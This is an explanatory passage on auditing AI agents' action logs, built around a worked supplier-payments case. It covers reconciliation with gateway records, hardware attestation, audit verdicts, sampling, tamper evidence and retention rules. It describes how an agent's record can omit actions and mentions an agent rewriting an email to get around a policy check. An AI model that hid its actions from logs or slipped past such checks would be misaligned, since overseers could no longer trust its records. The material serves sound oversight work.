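The auditor first looks up each of the agent's four entries in the gateway's log and finds them all, so the harness did not invent any payments. The auditor then looks up the gateway's five payments in the agent's record and finds only four. The missing one is G-205, a payment of €8,600 to the office-equipment dealer. The first check alone would not have revealed it.

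Ordinary operations also produce mismatches. The harness needed two attempts to pay the haulier, so its log may show two calls where the gateway shows one payment. If the gateway had accepted both, it would have issued two references and the firm would have paid the haulier twice. A payment just before midnight can have different dates in the two files. The firm should decide how to treat such cases before comparing the records, or it will be tempted to explain away whatever doesn't match.

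Reconciliation shows that a payment left the gateway without an entry in the agent's record. The missing entry has several possible explanations, and other records could help distinguish between them.

| Possible explanation | Record that could help |
|---|---|
| The harness sent the payment but wrote no entry | The model provider's copy, which should contain the tool call |
| The harness wrote an entry and somebody deleted it | A checkpoint from just after 16:48, which would count five entries |
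| The agent paid through a script or command | The provider's copy of the command, and the server's log of programs started |
| A person or another program used the agent's account | The network address or program identifier that the gateway saw |
| The gateway's log is wrong | The bank statement |

None of these is conclusive on its own. If the provider's copy has no tool call for the dealer, a person may have used the account, or a fault in the harness may have sent a payment that the model never proposed. If the evening checkpoint has four entries, the harness may never have written the fifth, or somebody may have deleted it before 18:00. For the similar email case, Zhao suggests having the gateway record which program sent each message.

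The gateway's log is evidence of completeness only for payments that go through the gateway. An agent with a company credit card could bypass it, so the auditor would also need to check the card statement. Zhao accepts that no reconciliation can rule out an action that avoided every recorded path. The firm can reduce this risk by removing such paths, for instance by not giving the agent a card and having the bank accept instructions only from the gateway.

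Banks record payments and mail servers record emails, but if an agent reads a confidential contract or deletes a file on its own server, the harness may be the only system that records it. The firm then has to set up a second one, such as a file server that another team runs and that logs each access.

### What hardware attestation adds

Another approach is to give outsiders evidence that the harness does not omit anything. *Attestation* is proof of which code ran on a machine. IETF's *RFC 9334* (2023) describes the usual arrangement. A component called a *root of trust*, often part of the processor, measures other components, typically by hashing their code, and signs the measurements. A verifier then compares these with the values for approved software. If the automation team had altered the harness to leave payments to the dealer out of the log, its hash would no longer match.

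TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) applies this to AI agents. OPAQUE, which sells protected computing environments, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. Version 0.1 of TRACE (2026) came out in June 2026 as a "Developer Preview", with a warning that later versions might be incompatible. In August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would provide vendor-neutral governance for the specification.

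A TRACE record is a single signed file that identifies the agent, the model and the hardware. It also contains a measurement of the software, a hash of the policy in force, and a hash and count of the agent's tool calls. For the supplier payments, it could show an outsider that the approved version of the harness ran under version 12 of the payment rules and counted four tool calls. A hash chain provides less evidence because it is equally valid whichever program wrote it.

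Attestation would not have revealed SWE-agent's missing tool calls, because SWE-agent dropped them while running exactly as its developers had released it. Attestation would only have confirmed that the official version was running. To conclude that a record is complete, somebody has to examine the approved code and establish that it records every action. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, claimed more than the evidence supports when he said that widespread use of TRACE would make it possible to limit what agents may do and to "prove what they actually did" (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

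The code may also behave differently once it is running. *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, treats the state of the hardware, the identity of the installed program and its behaviour while running as three separate layers of evidence. A matching hash at 09:00 identifies the program that the machine loaded, but does not show whether an attacker changed the program between then and 16:48.

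The TRACE record also misses actions taken outside the measured software. If a person used the agent's account to pay the dealer from a laptop, the record would correctly show four tool calls, but the gateway would show five payments. Attestation cannot show that the accounts manager approved the right invoice or that the bank moved the money. The reader also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

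The firm could close part of that gap by keeping the only password for the gateway account inside the protected environment. TRACE uses an AMD technology that, according to Infosecurity Magazine, encrypts a program's memory so that even the cloud provider's administrators cannot access it. As long as the approved code never reveals the password, nobody could log in as the agent from a laptop. The auditor could then rule out a laptop login as an explanation for G-205, but would still need the gateway's log to learn that there had been a fifth payment.

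## What an auditor tests

Suppose the firm tells its bank that "all actions of our payments agent are logged", and the bank wants an external auditor to confirm it. The auditor can't start with the log because the claim is too vague to check. "All actions" might mean only payments, or also every invoice the agent opened and every request the policy service refused. "Logged" might mean a line with a timestamp, or a full entry with the payee and the approver.

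### Turning the sentence into a claim

Zhao calls a claim about an agent *auditable* if it specifies four things before the verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the decision rule. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. Zhao adapts this definition from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial audits. Under it, practitioners check that they have suitable criteria and can obtain the evidence before they accept a job.

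| Element | In the firm's sentence | In a testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | None | Record-keeping rules, version 2: every payment needs an entry with the payee, amount, invoice and gateway reference |
| Actions and period | "All actions", no dates | Every payment that left the gateway under the agent's account from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | "Logged", no writer | Agent's record (harness), gateway log (gateway, run by treasury), account statement (bank) |
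| Decision rule | None | One payment without a matching entry contradicts the claim. A matching entry for every payment in a complete gateway log supports it |

Small differences in a claim's wording can change the result. If the claim covered "every payment that the agent made", the missing entry for the office-equipment dealer would not disprove it, because a person may have used the agent's account. The version in the table covers every payment *under the agent's account*, so G-205 contradicts it whoever sent the money. The firm and the auditor also need to agree on the decision rule before they compare files. Otherwise, the firm could look at G-205 and decide that payments after 16:30 don't count.

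The claim the auditor can test is much narrower than the statement the bank received. Even if the auditor found support for that claim, the bank would learn nothing about April or the emails the agent sent. An audit report should therefore state the exact claim tested next to the verdict.

### Three possible verdicts

Zhao's rule for a claim that every action met a policy has three possible verdicts:

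- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one action in scope violated the policy.
- *Supported*: evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each action complied.
- *Undecidable*: the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

An auditor can contradict a claim with one authenticated record of a violation, even if many other records have disappeared. If the violation is the absence of something, such as an approval, the auditor also needs to know that the log where it should appear is complete. Supporting a claim is much harder because it requires independent evidence that would have revealed any violating action.

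In *Auditable Agents*, an earlier paper from largely the same group, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also use the undecidable verdict, applying it to single actions. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the system logs. For example, if the firm's format had no field for an approver, the log would not show whether anyone had approved the payments.

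### The email case

In Zhao's teaching case, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". Its agent summarizes the documents in a legal matter and emails them. Zhao first rewrites the statement as a claim about emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Under version 3 of the firm's policy P-7, each such email must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email.

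The auditor starts with the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any outside address and includes an approval step. The configuration does not show what the agent sent in March, so the auditor cannot yet tell whether the claim is true. The auditor then compares logs from the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway.

| Email | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The server recorded a user's approval for this recipient and attachment, and the gateway recorded a matching delivery | Met the policy |
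| tx-23 | The agent's log has a click in its chat window. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the server's complete log has no grant for it | Violated the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration | Undecidable |
| An email missing from the agent's log | The gateway recorded it under an account that people share with the agent, and the server has no matching grant | Undecidable |

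Email tx-23 is enough to contradict the March claim. The user may well have meant to send it, and Zhao leaves that open. But the agent's own interface recorded the click, so the only evidence of the click comes from the party under audit. The authorization server would have separately recorded a grant, along with the recipient and attachment it covered. Without such a record, the auditor knows only that the interface logged a confirmation under the user's account.

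The verdict on tx-23 also depends on P-7. If another firm's policy accepted a click in the chat window, the missing grant would not be a violation. The auditor still could not support a claim that a person had approved every email, because the agent's software could have recorded clicks that nobody made.

Reporting a violation for tx-31 would be a mistake, because the grant may have existed before the firm lost the log. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a separate finding about record-keeping. The reasoning is persuasive, but Zhao constructed all the records and did not test whether auditors reach better verdicts this way. Zhao suggests a test in which researchers plant known violations, delete some of the records and count the correct and false verdicts.

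### Recording settings and access rights

For the payments claim, the auditor first requests the harness's recording settings for March and their change history. The settings include the log level, any sampling rate and the list of tools whose calls the harness records. November's settings are not enough because they may have changed since March. The auditor compares the list of recorded tools with the tools the agent could use. The automation team then runs each tool in a test environment at the auditor's request, including a call that the policy service refuses.

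The firm fails this test if any of these calls leaves no entry, or if somebody changed a setting without permission. It also fails if nobody can establish what the settings were on a given day, because the auditor then can't rule out that recording was off when the dealer's payment left the gateway.

The auditor next requests a list of every account that can edit or delete log entries and compares it with the people who are supposed to have that access. Such lists can be out of date, so the auditor also watches a member of the automation team try to change an entry. This should be a dummy entry, because changing a real one would damage the evidence. The system should refuse the change and record the attempt.

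The auditor should repeat the attempt with the harness's account and the agent's command line, since either may have permissions that the team member lacks. The firm fails if any attempt succeeds. For write-once storage, the auditor must also check the list of file versions.

### Recomputing the chain

The auditor gets the checkpoint for 4 March directly from the witness, so that the firm cannot alter it. The auditor then recomputes the hash chain with a program that the firm does not control and compares the result with the checkpoint, which has four entries and ends in e6b8. A different count or hash is a failure, unless the difference comes only from how the program formats the entries.

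The agent's record for 4 March passes this test even though a payment is missing. If no outside party holds a checkpoint, the auditor can report only that the file is internally consistent.

Replaying the chain produces no error if its last entry is missing or if an administrator has rebuilt it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* therefore overstates the test when it claims that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. The paper's library reports how many events it checked and where it found the first mismatch. The count becomes useful when the auditor can compare it with a count from outside the log.

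AERF (2026), an open format for signed receipts of agents' actions, includes a quick demonstration for auditors. A small program accepts a sample receipt and rejects a copy with one digit of an insurance claim number changed. This is a good check that the program works. In the next step of AERF's guide, the auditor runs the program on a sample of a firm's receipts, but this cannot reveal an action for which the firm never issued a receipt.

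### Tracing payments in both directions

Reconciling the agent's record with the gateway's log gives the auditor two tests. The test of completeness starts with the gateway's list, and the agent's record has no entry for G-205, which contradicts the March claim. The auditor should extract the list personally or watch the treasury team do it, because a careless filter could leave out payments. The auditor can also check the total of the gateway's five payments, €27,890, against the bank statement's total for the same payments. The four payments in the agent's record total only €19,290.

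The opposite test, which auditors call *occurrence*, is whether the events in a record really happened. The auditor traces the agent's entries to the gateway's log and the bank statement, and all four entries for 4 March pass. An entry would fail if it had no matching payment, if the payee or amount differed, or if another entry relied on the same payment. For instance, a false entry for the cleaning contractor could hide that the contractor was still waiting for €760.

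ISA 315, an international auditing standard, treats completeness and occurrence as separate properties, and one test can't stand in for the other.

### How large a sample needs to be

Auditors often check a sample instead of every transaction. Suppose the firm makes 1,000 payments over several months and five of them have no entry in the agent's record. An auditor draws 25 payments at random from the gateway's list. The probability that the sample contains none of the five is:

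```
975/1000 × 974/999 × 973/998 × 972/997 × 971/996 ≈ 0.88
```

The first fraction is the chance that one particular unlogged payment is among the 975 that the auditor did not draw. The second is the chance that another is also among them, given that the first is, and so on. The auditor therefore has only about a 12% chance of finding at least one unlogged payment.

| Payments drawn from the gateway's list | Chance of finding at least one of the five |
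|---|---|
| 25 | 12% |
| 100 | 41% |
| 450 | 95% |

If the auditor samples from the agent's own record instead, the chance of finding a missing payment is zero for any sample size. The record contains only the 995 payments that were logged, so the auditor could check every one and still miss the other five.

If 100 of the 1,000 payments had no entry, a sample of 25 would still miss all of them about 7% of the time, so a clean sample is weak evidence even against a problem that large. The auditor could truthfully report that all 25 sampled payments had entries, but not that every payment did. Zhao's rule for a supported claim covers every action, and Zhao deliberately leaves out sampling and *materiality* (how large an error must be to matter).

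An auditor has little reason to sample when testing for missing entries, because software can match 1,000 payment references in seconds. Sampling makes more sense for work that takes a person's time, such as reading an invoice and asking the manager what she approved.

### Matching approvals to arguments

For the €12,400 payment, the auditor requests the approval from the accounting software, the grant from the authorization server's log and the payment from the gateway's log. The auditor can use the harness's own approval field to identify which records to look for, but not as independent evidence of approval.

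The payee's bank account and the amount must match in all three records. The approval at 09:52 must come before the payment at 14:20, and the grant must have been valid when the harness sent the payment. The auditor checks that the accounts manager had authority to approve a payment that large. The payment fails the test if the amount or payee differs, if the complete grant log has no grant for it, or if the harness had already used the same grant for another payment. If the log is missing for that period, the result is undecidable.

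Zhao points out that the IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues has seven minimum audit fields. They include the requested action but not details such as its recipient. A system could therefore meet that minimum, but the auditor still couldn't match the approval to the payment from its audit log.

The manager does not have to approve every payment separately. Zhao's email policy allows one grant to cover several documents for the same recipient, partly because people who have to approve every action may stop reading what they approve. Similarly, the manager could approve ten invoices together if the grant listed the payee and amount for each. An auditor can't tell from a perfect match whether she understood what she was approving.

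### Clocks and old records

A clock error of a few seconds can change the apparent order of events. In Zhao's email case, the server recorded the approval of tx-19 at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15. If the server's clock had been five seconds fast, the approval would have appeared to come after the delivery, and the email would have seemed to violate the policy.

The auditor requests each system's time settings and log of clock corrections, then compares the times that different systems recorded for the same event. The test fails if the clocks differ by enough to change the order of an approval and an action. The auditor also needs to know each system's time zone. In central Europe, local time went from one hour ahead of UTC, the international reference time, to two hours ahead on 29 March 2026. A program that always subtracted one hour to convert local time to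 UTC would then record payments an hour late.

Finally, the auditor picks a payment from near the beginning of the firm's promised retention period and asks for everything about it. The firm has to find the entry, any details it stored separately, the grant, the gateway's record and the checkpoint, and present them in readable form. The firm fails if it has kept the hash but lost the payee and amount, or if it no longer has software that can open the file. A backup report cannot replace this test, because a successful backup does not guarantee that anyone can retrieve a particular payment.

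### Which tests apply to which record

An engineer's application log doesn't need to pass every test. But if the firm offers the log as evidence of a payment, the auditor should apply the audit-trail tests to the relevant entries.

| Test | Application log | Audit trail | Tamper-evident record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording settings | Yes, though deliberate gaps may be acceptable | Yes | Yes |
| Refused attempt to edit | Only if somebody relies on it as evidence | Yes | Useful, but the essential requirement is that an edit causes a mismatch |
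| Chain against outside checkpoint | No | Only if the entries form a chain | Yes |
| Gateway to record | Usually no, because many logs leave out entries by design | Yes | Yes, if the firm claims that it is complete |
| Record to gateway | For entries that the auditor uses | Yes | Yes |
| Approval to arguments | Usually impossible | Yes | Only if it contains the details or links to them |
| Clocks | Yes | Yes | Yes, including the source of any outside timestamp |
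| Old record | For as long as the firm keeps the log | Yes | Yes, with the checkpoint and any keys needed to check it |

### One day or a whole period

Some of these tests show only whether a control is suitable or works on the day of the audit. A system that refuses an edit in November may still have allowed one in March. A *test of design* checks whether a control, as the firm has set it up, could do its job. A *test over a period* checks whether the control worked throughout the months that the claim covers. Change histories, reconciliations and samples from different months help to show whether it did.

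Many software companies give their customers a SOC 2 report, for which an independent accountant examines the company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a specified date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often between six months and a year. A Type 1 report dated 30 November would be weak evidence for a claim about payments in March.

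Much of the published guidance on auditing AI logs consists of design tests. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, instructs assessors, as one step, to validate that a policy exists, written or not. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* include checking whether the firm has documented its use of the cloud platform's own logging. These checks are reasonable at the start of an audit, but a firm could pass both and still have no log entry for the €8,600 payment.

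### What assurance standards require

Some assurance standards only require a firm to protect its logs from changes, while others also require it to be able to detect changes. None of the requirements below is enough on its own to show that the agent's record for March was complete.

| Standard | Protection from change | Tamper evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Through general criteria on access and changes to systems | Not prescribed. The auditor tests it if the company includes it among its controls |
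| PCI DSS 4.0.1, requirement 10 | Required | Software must detect changes to existing log data and raise an alert, but outsiders need not be able to check |
| NIST SP 800-53, revision 5, control AU-9 | Required, with an alert when the system detects an unauthorized change | Cryptographic protection is a separate enhancement, which NIST includes in its baseline for high-impact systems |
| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.6.2.8 | Not specified in this control | Not required |
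| AIUC-1, control E015 | Access controls on stored logs are a core item | Supplemental in one published copy, and possibly stricter since |

PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, is the most specific of these about day-to-day logging. Requirement 10 lists events that the log must contain, including any pause in logging, and requires synchronized clocks. Its change detection goes beyond ordinary protection by alerting the firm's own staff if somebody edits an old entry. It doesn't give outsiders tamper evidence, because a supplier would still have to trust the staff to report the edit. The standard covers systems that handle card data, so it probably doesn't apply to an agent that pays suppliers by bank transfer.

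NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and its companion SP 800-53A explains how to assess them. An assessor examines documents, interviews staff and tests the mechanisms. For AU-9, the control that protects audit information, a suitable test would be to try to edit a log entry and check that the system refuses. NIST has separate controls for the choice of events, the content of entries, timestamps and retention, so passing an assessment of AU-9 alone is weak evidence that the log contains the right events, such as the payments an agent made.

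ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its control A.6.2.8 requires the organisation to decide in which phases of an AI system's life it will keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. The control does not require logs to be provably tamper-evident, although ISMS.online, a compliance-software company, writes that only such logs can withstand scrutiny. That may be good advice for a firm that expects a dispute.

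Sources disagree on whether AIUC-1, a newer standard written for AI agents, requires tamper-evident logs. *Log model activity*, myctrl.tools' copy of control E015, lists the control as mandatory, with a frequency of every 12 months. It treats logging and log storage as core items and tamper evidence as a supplemental item that a company "may include". In *halo-record*, however, the developer Brian Kuan counts AIUC-1 among the standards that now require tamper-evident logging.

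Kuan may be referring to a later version. By May 2026, the item on log integrity had a new number, and AERF paraphrases it as a requirement that logs be tamper-evident and independently verifiable. AERF doesn't state whether the item is mandatory, and its developers have an interest in the answer because they want AIUC-1 to name their format as acceptable evidence. A firm that needs the certificate should check the current text before it buys a logging product.

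The older wording also has a weakness that any later version should correct. Its example of good integrity protection makes "gaps, omissions, and reordering" detectable, and the suggested evidence includes a screenshot of write-once storage or documentation of hashed entries. Either could help to show that nobody changed the four entries for 4 March, but not that the harness had omitted a fifth. A screenshot also shows the setting only at the moment of capture.

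### What the research frameworks cover

Researchers have also proposed frameworks for making AI systems easier to audit, each covering different parts of a system's life. The framework in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* covers a model's training data, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Its entries include approvals, waivers of normal requirements, and attestations, which are signed-off statements, for example that an evaluation is complete. An auditor could use these entries to find out who allowed the firm to put model M-7 into the payments agent, and on what conditions. A strict version of the format could require an approval before every deployment.

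Nian and colleagues point out that this framework covers the life of a model and not the steps that an agent takes while it runs. It would not, for example, show who approved the machine-parts maker's invoice. Their own framework, *Auditable Agents*, is closer to the tests for the payments agent. It divides auditability into five dimensions:

- *action recoverability*: whether the record includes the relevant actions, with enough detail to reconstruct them
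- *lifecycle coverage*: whether it includes the surrounding steps, such as retries, approvals and handovers
- *policy checkability*: whether somebody can decide from the record if the agent followed the rules
- *responsibility attribution*: whether the record connects each action to the people and programs behind it
- *evidence integrity*: whether the record has protection against undetected changes

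Lifecycle coverage is easy to overlook. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that rewrites an email after it fails a policy check, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contained only the final email, an auditor would not see the blocked attempt and could not tell whether the agent had simply done its work or had found a way around the rule.

The framework also defines measures for the dimensions, including the *action coverage rate*, which is the fraction of relevant actions that appear in the record. For 4 March, it is four out of five, or 80%. An auditor with only the agent's file would count four actions and calculate 100%, so the measure is useful only if the total comes from another source, such as the gateway.

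The scale for evidence integrity must also be interpreted with care. It runs from level 0, with no protection, through append-only and hash-chained records to level 3, where the system signs its entries. Level 3 is meant to let outsiders verify a record without relying on the system that wrote it. But a firm that holds the signing key can rewrite the record and sign it again, and the scale has no level for a checkpoint held by somebody else. The payments agent could therefore reach level 3 and still fail the chain test.

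Nian and colleagues support the framework with results from three of their own tools. One, Aegis, checks an agent's tool calls before they run and writes a signed, hash-chained record of each decision. It blocked all 48 attacks the researchers selected and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which would be negligible for a payment that takes nearly two seconds. Aegis recorded which agent made each call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

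Another tool is meant to help an auditor work out which agent wrote which passage after a log has disappeared. It places statistical patterns in the text that each agent generates, which the auditor can later read with the right key. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text units correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, accuracy fell to 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the other methods they tried. The method may help with a disputed report that several agents wrote, but it would not show whether the bank had paid the dealer.

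The third tool scans code before deployment, and it found 617 security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects. Nian and colleagues treat these as an indirect sign of poor auditability because, for instance, an agent tool that doesn't check its input may produce unreliable records. That is plausible, but the scan didn't measure whether an auditor could reconstruct the agents' actions. The researchers acknowledge that nobody outside their group has replicated the results and that they haven't fully audited a deployed system.

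Their most practical proposal is the *Auditability Card*, a short set of questions that an agent's developer or operator answers in public. A card for the payments agent might look like this:

| Question on the card | Possible answer for the payments agent |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Calls to the payment tool, with the payee, amount and invoice |
| Which phases does it cover? | Policy check, approval and result. Retries appear only in the application log |
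| Which policies can software check? | Supplier is on the approved list, and a grant covers the payment |
| What chain of responsibility is available? | Accounts manager, agent and gateway account |
| What protects the record from modification? | A hash chain and an evening checkpoint held by a witness |
| What happens if logs are missing? | The gateway log and bank statement still show the payment but not who approved it |

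The card would help a bank or customer decide which records to request before commissioning an audit. But the firm fills in the card, and none of the questions requires the firm to name who writes each record. The firm could answer the first question honestly even though the dealer's payment is missing, because that payment may never have gone through the payment tool. Zhao's worksheet for auditable claims adds the writers, the period and the decision rule, and Zhao recommends that operators publish the worksheet with the card.

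## How long records are kept and how they are deleted

When the auditor asks about the €12,400 payment in November, the records from 4 March are eight months old. Some may already be gone, because the automation team, the treasury team and the model provider each delete data on their own schedule.

### Why the periods differ

An engineer who investigates the slow payment to the haulier will probably do so within days. After a few weeks, an application log is little help in fixing faults, and it may contain personal details that nobody meant to keep. Many teams therefore delete these logs automatically after about a month.

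An audit trail has to last as long as somebody can demand an explanation. National accounting and tax laws in the EU typically require firms to keep invoices and payment vouchers for five to ten years. The firm will want to keep its evidence of approval just as long, so suppose it chooses eight years.

A tamper-evident record is harder to preserve because the file alone isn't enough to verify it. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing digitally signed permissions on agents' actions, the auditor verifies the log using its checkpoints and public keys. The firm has to keep several items like these for the full eight years.

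| Item lost | Effect on a check in later years |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint from the witness | The auditor can test only whether the chain is consistent with itself |
| Description of the entry format | The auditor can read the entries but may be unable to recompute their hashes |
| Public key, with evidence of when it was valid | The auditor cannot rely on the signatures |
| Payee, amount and invoice, if the chain has only their hash | The entry shows little more than a call to the payment tool |
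| Key that decrypts those details | The same as losing the details |

Hash functions and signature methods also become less secure over time. If researchers find a weakness in the one the firm used in March, a forger might eventually exploit it. The firm can have the old record timestamped again with a newer method while the original method is still secure.

Teams can easily overlook how long to keep the second writer's log. If the treasury team treats the gateway's log as an ordinary server log and deletes it after 90 days, the auditor can't reconcile it with the agent's record in November. The auditor would still find a fifth payment on the bank statement, but emails sent by an agent don't appear on one. The gateway's log and the authorization server's log should therefore be kept for as long as the audit trail.

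The model provider's copy of the tool calls may be deleted first. In 2025, OpenAI's default was to keep API data for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and it agreed with some customers to keep none for that purpose. Retention periods vary between providers and products and change over time, so the firm should check its contract. If it wants to use the provider's copy as evidence, it should download the copy soon after each run and give it to a team that doesn't run the agent.

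### What storage costs

The full version of *Agent Flight Recorder* stored 512 bytes per event. At that size, an operator whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would need:

```
10,000 actions × 365 days × 512 bytes = 1,868,800,000 bytes
                                      ≈ 1.9 GB a year
```

Eight years of entries would take up about 15 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The supplier-payments agent, with five payments a day, would produce less than 1 MB a year.

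If the operator also kept 50 KB of prompts and model outputs for each action, it would need another 182.5 GB a year, about a hundred times as much as for the action records alone. Storage cost is therefore a plausible reason to delete conversations early, but it doesn't justify deleting the record of who was paid.

### The AI Act's six months

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping the automatic logs of high-risk systems. Article 19 applies to *providers*, which develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name, and Article 26(6) applies to *deployers*, the organisations that use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the documentation that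 financial services law already requires.

If the Act covered the payments agent, which it probably doesn't, the six-month minimum for the 4 March entries would end on 4 September. An operator that kept them no longer than that would have deleted them two months before the auditor asked. But the retention period must also suit the system's purpose, which can require keeping logs much longer. The operator of a recruitment system, for example, would struggle to defend deleting logs while rejected applicants could still bring a discrimination claim.

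Both articles cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If a software vendor hosts the harness and holds the log file, the deployer may have no logs to keep. Article 19 applies to the vendor if it is also the system's provider, but a company that only hosts the file may be neither provider nor deployer. The deployer can avoid this gap by putting the retention period in the hosting contract.

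Neither duty applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include both articles.

| Type of high-risk system | Log retention duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
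| Systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, another law firm's overview, lists no change to the six-month minimum. It also describes an exception for older systems. A provider that lawfully placed a system on the market before the relevant date can supply more units of the same type and model without meeting the new obligations, until the design changes significantly. Providers of agents will have to decide whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

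Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law. If CEN publishes its traceability standard on 30 May 2027 as planned, providers of stand-alone systems will have about six months to apply it.

The ten-year duty in Article 18, which people sometimes confuse with the six months, covers a provider's technical documentation. This documentation describes how the system works and doesn't include log entries for individual payments. The ten years run from the date the system goes on the market.

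### What the SEC means by an audit trail

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or on their own account. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (2012) requires them to keep one large class of records for at least six years, the first two in an easily accessible place.

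Firms that kept these records electronically once had to use write-once storage exclusively, as FINRA's *Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022) explains. FINRA examines most US broker-dealers. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, firms have been able to choose between write-once storage and a system with an audit trail. SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) lists what that trail must include:

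- every modification or deletion of the record
- the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes it
- the identity of the individual responsible, if applicable
- anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original

This is an edit history, which is much narrower than an audit trail as NIST defines it. It would show that somebody changed €12,400 to €21,400, but not who approved the payment, unless the original record included that.

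The rule covers only some of an agent's actions. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the audit trail requirement applies to the final records that the Commission's rules require, such as the daily list of purchases and sales, and not to drafts. If an agent bought shares for a broker-dealer, the purchase would have to appear in that list. The prompt, the policy check and any earlier attempts that the system refused might not appear anywhere.

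If the agent later edited the list, the trail would have to include the time of the edit. The proposed rule would have required the date and time of "operator entries" and the name of the individual. After a commenter pointed out that the actor is often an automated process, the SEC dropped "operator entries" and required the individual's identity only "if applicable". This makes sense for software in general, but a firm could comply without recording for whom the agent made the edit.

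The SEC offered the choice because many firms maintained write-once systems only to satisfy the rule. Its staff usually asked for records from the systems firms used every day, which were easier to search. They asked for the write-once copy if they suspected someone had altered a record.

The SEC argues that an audit trail gives the same protection as write-once storage, because an examiner can test whether the system re-creates an original after a change. That test is useful, but an administrator might still be able to edit the history itself. A firm that expects disputes about its agents therefore has good reason to keep at least the audit trail in write-once storage. The SEC allows firms to use one method for some records and the other for the rest.

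### Other sector rules

The security rule under HIPAA, the US law on health information, sets an often-cited six-year retention period for documentation, such as written policies and required records of actions or assessments. The rule separately requires mechanisms that record activity in systems with electronic health information, but it doesn't set a retention period for the resulting logs. An agent that opens a patient's file should therefore leave a log entry, but how long the entry must be kept depends on the organisation's own analysis and on other laws.

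PCI DSS 4.0.1 requires 12 months of audit-log history, with the latest three months immediately available for analysis. This would preserve the payments agent's March entries until the following March, but only if the agent worked in an environment with card data.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that drug makers and other regulated companies must keep. It requires a time-stamped audit trail of "operator entries and actions" that create, modify or delete these records, and companies must keep the trail for at least as long as the records. The FDA wrote that phrase with human operators in mind, but a company that lets an agent change a production record would be unwise to argue that the agent isn't an operator. The company should decide in advance how the trail will identify both the agent and the responsible employee.

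| Rule | Record it covers | Minimum period | Does it reach an agent's actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | Six months | Yes, if the system is high-risk and the logs are under the provider's or deployer's control |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers' required business records | Six years for one large class | The resulting trade or edit, but not necessarily the steps before it |
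| HIPAA security rule | Required documentation | Six years | Activity logging does, but with no stated period |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Audit logs of systems in scope for card data | 12 months | Yes, within those systems |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Changes to records that FDA rules require | As long as the record | Changes to those records, though the text refers to operators |

None of these rules is likely to cover the firm's supplier payments, which is why its eight years come from accounting law.

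### Erasing one person from a chain

Suppose the cleaning contractor is a sole trader. Her name, bank account and €760 payment are personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 17 gives her a right to have such data erased in certain circumstances, unless the firm needs it to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. The firm can refuse to erase the payment record while accounting law requires the firm to keep it. It would have a much weaker case for keeping an email about her illness that the harness copied into a prompt.

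Organisations often keep every log in case they need it to demonstrate compliance. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) warns against this, because logging is itself data processing under the GDPR. It recommends keeping erased data out of logs, storing only what is essential and setting an expiry date. In 2022, Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation whose logs contained too much information about erasure requests.

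When the eight years end, the firm can delete the oldest part of its chain without damaging the rest. If it removes all four entries for 4 March but keeps their final hash, e6b8, a verifier can use that hash as the starting value for the next entry. This works for deletion by date, but not if the firm must erase only the contractor's entry, because the later hashes depend on it.

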